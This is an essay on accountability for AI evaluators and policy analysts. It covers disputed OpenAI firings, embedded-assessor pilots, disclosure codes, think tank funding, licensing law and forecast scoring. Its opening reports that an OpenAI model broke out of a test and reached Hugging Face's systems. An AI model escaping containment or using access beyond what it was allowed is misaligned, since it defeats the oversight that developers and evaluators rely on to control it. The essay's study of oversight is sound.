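A dispute at OpenAI this autumn shows how little outsiders can find out about a dismissal. In the summer, an OpenAI model had broken out of a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. OpenAI then fired Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct in how the three handled sensitive information, and did not link the firings to METR. Korbak said the company had told him, orally and not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her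 access to it for recruiting and had not removed that access when she asked.

Either account could be right. A developer must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, but "mishandled sensitive information" is also a convenient charge against someone whose job is to talk to outsiders. An independent tribunal could have read the messages in private and published a finding. Instead, after losing their jobs, the three wrote an open letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two of its advisory bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

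The letter warned that OpenAI might use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. OpenAI has kept working with METR. But the letter also said former colleagues were afraid to speak, and an outside evaluator will struggle to detect that fear.

### Tom Cunningham and OpenAI's economic research

Employees who study AI's effects on society have even less protection than safety researchers. The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. A few months later, *Wired* reported, based on four anonymous sources, that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms and that this had contributed to at least two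 departures.

OpenAI replied that it had expanded its economic research under its chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and that the team produced rigorous analysis for the public and policymakers. After Cunningham left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in a memo that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems. According to Particle News' *OpenAI faces scrutiny over economic research as departures highlight publishing limits*, the economists report to the chief global affairs officer, whose job includes lobbying.

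The reports do not prove that OpenAI suppressed a particular finding. Kwon's view is also reasonable for a company, which has no duty to fund research that hurts it. The reporting line is a stronger reason for concern, because an executive responsible for OpenAI's political interests has power over the people who study whether its products destroy jobs. Readers of a favourable study cannot know whether an unfavourable one exists.

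Brundage's departure in 2024 is a less dramatic example. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he wanted more independence and freedom to publish, though he still called OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work. People who value independence most are likely to leave first, so a developer can end up with a compliant research team without censoring anyone.

A professional code could require company economists to announce each study before they have results and, if they abandon it, to explain why publicly. The developer could still refuse to fund a topic, but it could no longer hide a result by not publishing it.

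### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer but answer to another employer, so they should have an employee's knowledge and an outsider's freedom. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents like the one at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells evaluations, so it benefits from this conclusion, but the timing of the problem supports its argument.

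On 18 September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with five minimum conditions for embedding evaluators. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Two months later OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's terms meet some of the letter's conditions much better than others.

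| The letter's condition | Terms of OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|
| Independence and full editorial control | Transluce takes no payment and controls its report, but OpenAI must approve the staff it sends |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | Four organisations |
| Open methods and findings, with direct access to the board | Transluce's full report goes to the board's Safety and Security Committee; OpenAI can request redactions from the public version |
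| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Transluce can take disputes to the committee; its announcement mentions no protection from lawsuits and no guaranteed funding |
| The same access as highly privileged employees | Narrower access, which varies by evaluator |

Transluce's chief executive signed the letter, but Transluce then accepted terms that fall short of it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December to read models' raw reasoning and study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They may not publish results about internal-only models, which are the ones the public knows least about. Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, a rule that other evaluators should copy.

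Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They may publish what they learn from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, but they may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these terms and concludes that the programme is welcome but does not meet Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. Goodfire's role is different because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares that role to contract work.

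The confirmation rule has a fair purpose, because employees repeat rumours and misremember things, but it also lets OpenAI keep an employee's warning out of the report if Apollo can't prove it some other way. NPR reported that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. After the October firings, an anxious employee may well stay silent. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

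Evaluators who work outside the developer also face pressure to get along with it. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR acknowledged that it had set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out weak claims is often good practice. But an evaluator that applies a stricter test to unflattering claims than to flattering ones will produce a biased report, even if every sentence in it is true.

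Resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants are the obvious precedent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began placing inspectors at plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Its rules require plant owners to give inspectors office space and the same immediate, unfettered access as regular employees. The NRC has usually posted at least two inspectors at each site and moved them after several years so that they don't get too close to the plant's staff. Apollo's six people will do about two person-years of work at OpenAI, roughly as much as two inspectors do at one plant in a year.

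The difference in legal authority matters more than the difference in hours. A nuclear inspector works for a regulator that can fine the plant's owner or shut down the plant, and the owner cannot veto the inspector, end the posting or edit the findings. OpenAI's assessors have access by agreement, and none of them can stop a training run.

Even the inspectors' powers did not prevent serious corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving less than a centimetre of steel lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspectors had worked at the site throughout. A report from the owner that was available to them included a photograph from 2000 of rust-coloured deposits running down the lid, but nobody at the NRC acted on it.

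The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the general point. Embedded evaluators will see far more than two inspectors can, including millions of transcripts, and could overlook the equivalent of that photograph just as easily. They should decide before they arrive which findings would change their conclusion, and record which material they examined and which they only had permission to examine. They also need a duty like the actuary's. If they find a serious danger and the board does not respond within a few days, they should have to tell the government, and the developer's confidentiality agreement should say so from the start.

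## Policy analysts and advice that cannot be tested in advance

A reviewer could repeat some of an embedded evaluator's tests, but can usually check little of a policy analyst's advice that way. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model broke into a test network in 6 of 40 attempts. An analyst who uses that result to advise Congress must also forecast what later models will do and decide how much delay to accept for a given gain in safety. Two competent analysts can therefore accept the evaluator's result and still recommend opposite votes.

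A disciplinary panel would therefore struggle to name a standard that bad advice had breached. New Zealand's State Services Commission (2000) defined high-quality advice as free and frank, with a range of practical options and the intended effect of each. A panel could use that definition against a paper that offered only one option, but not against a paper that recommended the wrong option. In *Policy Analysts, Clients, and Social Scientists*, Behn preferred to ask whether the analysis helped the client do his or her job. That test works for a senator's adviser but works badly for AI policy, because much of the analysis comes from research groups that write for the public and depend on donors.

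### Three roles and one bill

Analysts also disagree about what their job is. Jenkins-Smith (1982), in *Professional roles for policy analysts*, described some as objective technicians, some as advocates of causes they choose, and some as unquestioning proponents of their employers' positions. He argued that any serious code must account for these differences. In their textbook *Policy Analysis*, David Weimer and Aidan Vining describe similar roles: the objective technician, the issue advocate and the client's advocate. They say that every analyst has to balance honest analysis, loyalty to the client and a personal view of the good society, and that the roles differ in which comes first.

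The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers, shows how far apart the roles can be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scheme would cost $500 million a year and that an AI catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The scheme pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe by at least

$500 million / $10 trillion = 1 in 20,000

Nobody can measure whether the annual chance of a catastrophe is now closer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. If it is 1 in 1,000, the verifiers need to prevent only one catastrophe in 20 to cover the scheme's cost, but if it is 1 in 100,000, the scheme would cost more than it saved even if it prevented all of them.

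| Role | What the analyst would write about the bill | Main duty | Clear misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective technician | The break-even figure, both estimates of the risk, and a comparison with other schemes | Accuracy, even if the result embarrasses the client | Leaving out the estimate that the client dislikes |
| Client's advocate, for a member of Congress who supports the bill | A case for the bill that leads with the 1 in 1,000 | Loyalty, including a private warning about weak points in the case | Telling the member that the evidence is settled |
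| Issue advocate, for a group that fears human extinction | A call to pass the bill and make it stricter | Openness about the cause and who pays for it | Posing as a neutral expert |

An issue advocate who thought regulation would give China the lead in AI could oppose the bill using the same arithmetic, but starting from 1 in 100,000. Even the technician's version involves values, because the $10 trillion includes a judgement about what a life is worth.

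Weimer and Vining describe both kinds of advocate as using ambiguity in the evidence. A code that required neutrality from everyone would turn advocates' ordinary work into misconduct. Requiring analysts to declare their role would make more sense, since advocates who pass for technicians are the most likely to mislead readers.

Declaring a role does not help an analyst whose client deletes an inconvenient estimate. The analyst can object, resign, leak the estimate, or combine these, for instance by resigning and then publishing it. Each option has drawbacks for the analyst, and analysts on a developer's staff may lose their shares.

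### Codes with little enforcement

Public administrators and programme evaluators have had codes for decades. The American Society for Public Administration tells its members to give officials accurate, honest and comprehensive advice. The American Evaluation Association asks its members for systematic methods, competence and integrity, but its principles are guidance and it has no tribunal to enforce them. Neither society can stop anyone from advising a government, and the Canadian credential for evaluators is voluntary.

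The International City/County Management Association, a professional body for people who run American towns and counties, enforces its code by investigating complaints, and it can publicly censure or expel members. But many of its cases concern conduct that a committee can easily establish, such as supporting a candidate in an election or leaving a job after less than two years, and it does not try to decide whether a manager's advice about something like a new road was right.

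One professional society did try to judge policy advice. In 1969 the US Senate was debating Safeguard, a system for defending American missile silos against a Soviet attack. George Rathjens, an opponent, calculated that about a quarter of the missiles would survive an attack without Safeguard. Albert Wohlstetter, a supporter, put the figure at about 5% and asked the Operations Research Society of America to investigate the opponents' testimony. In 1971 a committee of the society reported that some of the opponents' analysis was misleading or wrong, and published guidelines for the profession.

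The committee had reasonable grounds for checking the arithmetic, since missile calculations can contain plain errors. But it looked mostly at the side Wohlstetter had accused, the opponents refused to take part, and some of the society's members objected to the inquiry. An AI society that accepted complaints about policy advice should expect the same problem. A company fighting a bill could file a complaint about every analyst who supported it, and a panel that dealt only with the complaints it received would scrutinise only one side.

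### How economists came to disclose their ties

Economists chose a more modest rule that requires authors to disclose who pays them. The American Economic Association had discussed members' outside interests several times since the 1940s, but it acted only in response to the film *Inside Job* (2010), according to Bruegel's *Ethical economists* (2012). The film accused prominent economists of taking money from the financial industry while advising the public about it. In one example, Iceland's Chamber of Commerce paid the Columbia professor Frederic Mishkin $124,000 to co-write a reassuring report on the country's financial system in 2006, two years before its main banks collapsed.

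Gerald Epstein and Jessica Carrick-Hagenbarth, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, studied 19 academic financial economists and found that most had ties to private financial firms but seldom disclosed them. They organised an open letter asking for a code of ethics. The American Economic Association set up a committee under Robert Solow, a Nobel laureate, and adopted new rules on 5 January 2012 (American Economic Association, 2012). The rules took effect on 1 July, according to the UCLA Faculty Association's *Full Disclosure at AEA Begins Tomorrow*.

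Under the American Economic Association's *Disclosure Policy*, authors who submit an article to its journals must state

- who paid for the research
- every interested party that has given them $10,000 or more in total over the past three years, including help in kind such as access to data
- any relevant post they hold as an officer or director, paid or unpaid
- the same ties for close relatives and partners
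- whether anyone had the right to review the paper before its release

A party counts as "interested" if it has a financial, ideological or political stake in the article. If an author hides a tie to such a party, the journal can withdraw its acceptance or attach a public note to the published article, and the association's executive committee decides on any further action.

AI evaluators could borrow much of this. The three-year period would cover the former employees and consultants whom AEF-1's question on employment misses. The rule on relatives includes more relatives than the spouses, partners and dependants that AEF-1 covers. Free credits for using a developer's models would count as help in kind.

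The association publishes the statements with each article. The Western Economic Association's *Disclosure Policy* closely follows the 2012 rules, and the National Bureau of Economic Research has a similar policy. It is much harder to tell whether economists also changed what they wrote, because nobody can see the papers they would have written under the old rules.

The rules also would not have applied to Mishkin's report on Iceland, which caused the scandal, because it was not a journal article. For opinion pieces and testimony to legislators, the American Economic Association only "urges" economists to disclose. Yet disclosure matters more in testimony than in journals, because legislators usually can't spot a slanted assumption, whereas journal referees are experts who often can. The House of Representatives could fix part of this. It already makes witnesses disclose related federal grants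 and payments from foreign governments, and it could add payments from companies.

### Who pays for AI policy research

In August 2026 OpenAI announced $1 million in grants for 14 policy projects, plus up to $1 million in credits for its models. The recipients include the conservative American Enterprise Institute (AEI), the Progressive Policy Institute and the Tax Foundation (Chalfant, 2026, *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*). AEI and the liberal Urban Institute will together study AI's effects on American workers. The Progressive Policy Institute will design a new system of benefits for an economy changed by AI.

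The recipients have a decent defence. An average of about $71,000 in cash per project is small for a large think tank, OpenAI publicly named the winners, and a joint study by a conservative and a liberal institute is hard to slant. Think tanks also have policies to protect their independence. AEI takes no institutional positions, so its scholars speak for themselves. The Brookings Institution publishes a list of its donors and bars them from determining its findings. At RAND, reviewers who did not work on a study check it before publication.

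These policies are designed to stop a donor from dictating a conclusion, but they do much less to stop a donor from choosing which questions are studied and who studies them. OpenAI solicited the proposals and picked the winners, and all the projects are meant to "promote economic opportunity and societal resilience" in an age of AI. That theme leaves room for useful work on jobs and benefits, but little room for a study of whether developers should slow down.

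A donor can shift a debate by funding analysts who already agree with them, without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 50 analysts support a bill, 50 oppose it, and each writes one report a year. A donor who dislikes the bill then gives 20 of the opponents enough money to write three reports each. The opponents now produce 90 reports and the supporters 50, so 64% of the reports oppose a bill on which the analysts are evenly split. Even if every report is honest and discloses its funder, a legislator who counts them will be misled. Developers could reduce this effect by paying into a fund and letting an outside panel choose the projects.

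Donors may also affect whom a think tank keeps. In 2017 Barry Lynn, who studied monopolies at the think tank New America, praised a European fine on Google. Google and its former chief executive Eric Schmidt were major donors to New America, which soon parted with Lynn and his team. New America denied that Google had anything to do with this and blamed Lynn's lack of openness with colleagues. Outsiders could not tell whether Google had influenced the decision, but the possibility alone gave other scholars there reason to be careful about criticizing donors.

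Critics have found similar ties among people who warn about AI. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reported that allies of Anthropic back organisations that publicise AI's possible harms. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that a United Nations panel on AI had close links to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties justify disclosure, but they are weak evidence of bias, because these donors, like METR's, may fear AI as well as profit from it.

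The money behind open campaigning is larger and often harder to trace. Leading the Future, a political fundraising group that opposes strict AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who OpenAI says gave in a personal capacity. But the head of Build American AI, an advocacy group that Leading the Future funds, named OpenAI as one of his four funders, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. A Leading the Future spokesman replied that neither the group nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI. Futurism's *Open Secrets* accused OpenAI of using a child-safety coalition as a front group.

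Supporters of regulation hide donors too. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticised pro-safety campaigners for routing money through a type of non-profit that does not have to name its donors. It noted that Leading the Future discloses all its donors, although Build American AI almost certainly has some undisclosed ones. If campaigners on both sides hide their funders, an analyst who cites either side's research may not know who paid for it.

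### The case against licensing policy advice

Licensing would give a professional body real power over analysts, but a licensing board can use that power to penalise critics, as one did in Oregon. In 2013 Mats Järlström's wife got a ticket from a red-light camera. Järlström had trained in electrical engineering in Sweden and had no American licence. He spent three years studying how cities time their yellow lights, and found that the standard formula ignored drivers who have to slow down for a legal turn. When he emailed his findings to Oregon's engineering board and asked for help, it told him he had broken the law by calling himself an engineer. In 2016 it fined him $500 for using the title and for sending his criticism of the formula to members of the public.

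Järlström sued, and the board refunded the fine and conceded that it had violated his right to free speech. Beckerman (2018), in *Jarlstrom v. Aldridge et al*, the federal ruling that followed, separated the ban on unlicensed practice from the rule about the title:

- **Practice.** Oregon may still require a licence for engineering work done for clients. The judge left this law in place because Järlström had not shown a realistic danger that it would seriously restrict other people's protected speech.
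- **Title.** Oregon may not reserve the bare word "engineer" for licence holders. The judge reasoned that the word has no fixed meaning, unlike "M.D." or "certified public accountant".

In 2020 the Institute of Transportation Engineers changed its recommended formula along the lines Järlström had proposed. His case is a strong argument against letting a board decide who may criticise public policy, because he was right and the board never had to show that his calculations were wrong.

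The same reasoning would protect most AI policy analysts. A state could hardly reserve the title "policy analyst", though it could protect a specific one such as "registered AI auditor". An analyst who publishes independent work is in Järlström's position. Paid analysts have less protection. One of the people Oregon had punished wrote a memo at the request of a group campaigning against a dump, and Beckerman thought Oregon could probably apply the law to him because he was working for a client.

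Since then the law has moved towards protecting professionals' speech. In the US Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), eight of the nine justices sided with a counsellor who challenged Colorado's ban on "conversion therapy" for minors as applied to talk therapy. They held that the ban restricted speech according to viewpoint, and that professionals' speech gets no less protection than anyone else's. They also observed that licensing laws have traditionally set qualifications, and that this tradition does not entitle a state to dictate a professional's point of view.

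A state board that punished analysts for understating AI risk would almost certainly lose in court under this ruling. A requirement to report the uncertainty in every forecast would be harder to classify, since it restricts what analysts write without favouring a side. Justice Kagan wrote separately that neutral rules like this raise a more difficult question. The safest rule would be a duty to disclose funding, because the Supreme Court still gives states more room to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech. But a free report on AI policy may not count as commercial speech.

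Critics think the Court went too far. An essay on SCOTUSblog asked whether states can now effectively regulate any professional speech, and whether they could stop a therapist from advising a patient to commit suicide. Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* argued that professions have lost much of their legal power over what members tell clients. The majority noted that malpractice suits require proof of injury, which leaves more room for speech. That remedy is nearly useless for policy advice, because nobody can prove what would have happened under a different law.

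The Supreme Court has not said whether a state may require a licence for work that consists only of advice, and lower courts disagree. Elizabeth Brokamp, a therapist who wants to treat clients in other states by video, lost her challenge to New York's licensing law but won against the District of Columbia's, and an appeal is pending, according to Reason's *Does the First Amendment protect the right to practice therapy* (2026). Her lawyers argue that no occupation made up of speech, including law, should need a licence.

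Suderman (2026) reported that in April the Supreme Court declined to hear two cases about companies that make maps and images without a surveyor's licence. In one, a lower court had decided that North Carolina was mainly regulating conduct (CLEAR, *North Carolina case on drone mapping license*). On 16 November the Court also declined to hear a challenge by doctors to a California rule requiring their training courses to discuss implicit bias. Thomas (2026) dissented in *Khatibi v. Yip*, joined by Justice Alito. Declining to hear a case does not endorse the lower court's ruling, so a state that licensed paid AI policy advisers would face years of litigation with an uncertain result.

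The First Amendment binds governments, so a private society could still adopt a code for analysts and expel those who break it. But the democratic objection applies to the society too if governments start listening only to its members. AI policy affects who bears risks and who gets rich, and people without credentials are entitled to argue about both. A society of established experts would also tend to treat unusual views as a sign of incompetence. In 2015 such a society might well have censured an analyst for predicting that AI would write most of the leading laboratories' software within about ten years.

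### Scoring forecasts instead

Analysts could compete on their record instead, by publishing forecasts that anyone can score later. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If an analyst gives an event probability *p*, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the score for that forecast is

(*p* − *o*)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The score also rewards honesty. If an analyst really believes that the probability is *q* but publishes *p*, the score that the analyst should expect is

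*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

This is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so exaggerating makes the expected score worse.

Suppose two imaginary analysts had made these forecasts on 1 August 2026.

| Forecast | Outcome | Bold analyst | Score | Cautious analyst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's governor signs AB 1405 by 30 September | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
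| The House passes the FRONTIER Act by 15 September | No | 10% | 0.01 | 40% | 0.16 |
| OpenAI announces embedded outside assessors by 30 November | Yes | 30% | 0.49 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Average | | | 0.17 | | 0.19 |

The bold analyst wins narrowly. If OpenAI had waited until December, the bold analyst's average would have been 0.04 and the cautious analyst's still 0.19. Three forecasts are far too few to rank anyone. A fair comparison needs dozens of questions that both analysts must answer, so that neither can choose only easy ones.

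Scoring works much worse for catastrophes. Suppose the true chance of an AI disaster is 1% a year. One analyst correctly estimates 1%, and another estimates 0.01%. In every year without a disaster, the second analyst gets a slightly better score. The chance of 20 years without a disaster is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so the analyst who understated the danger a hundredfold will probably have the better record after 20 years.

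Readers can't yet check forecasts of distant events, so they have to judge forecasters by their short-term accuracy, which may be a poor guide. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on short-term questions, gave 0.38%. Superforecasters also gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Those probabilities have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, so the experts did better, though still badly. The institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

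Most policy advice is also conditional. An analyst might say that the yearly chance of a disaster is 2% without a law and 1% with it. Congress will either pass the law or not, so at most one of these forecasts can be scored, and the difference between them, which is the actual advice, cannot be. A good warning can also damage the record of the analyst who gives it. If an analyst publishes a 30% chance of disaster without mentioning new laws, and Congress responds with a law that prevents it, the analyst scores worse than a colleague who saw no danger.

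Analysts who cannot test their advice in advance can partly make up for this by forecasting near-term events that their argument implies. Someone who supports compulsory audits because they think developers overlook serious flaws could predict how many of the first ten audits will find one. An opponent who expects the audits to be a formality could answer the same question, and both would learn how accurate they were within a year or two of the law taking effect.
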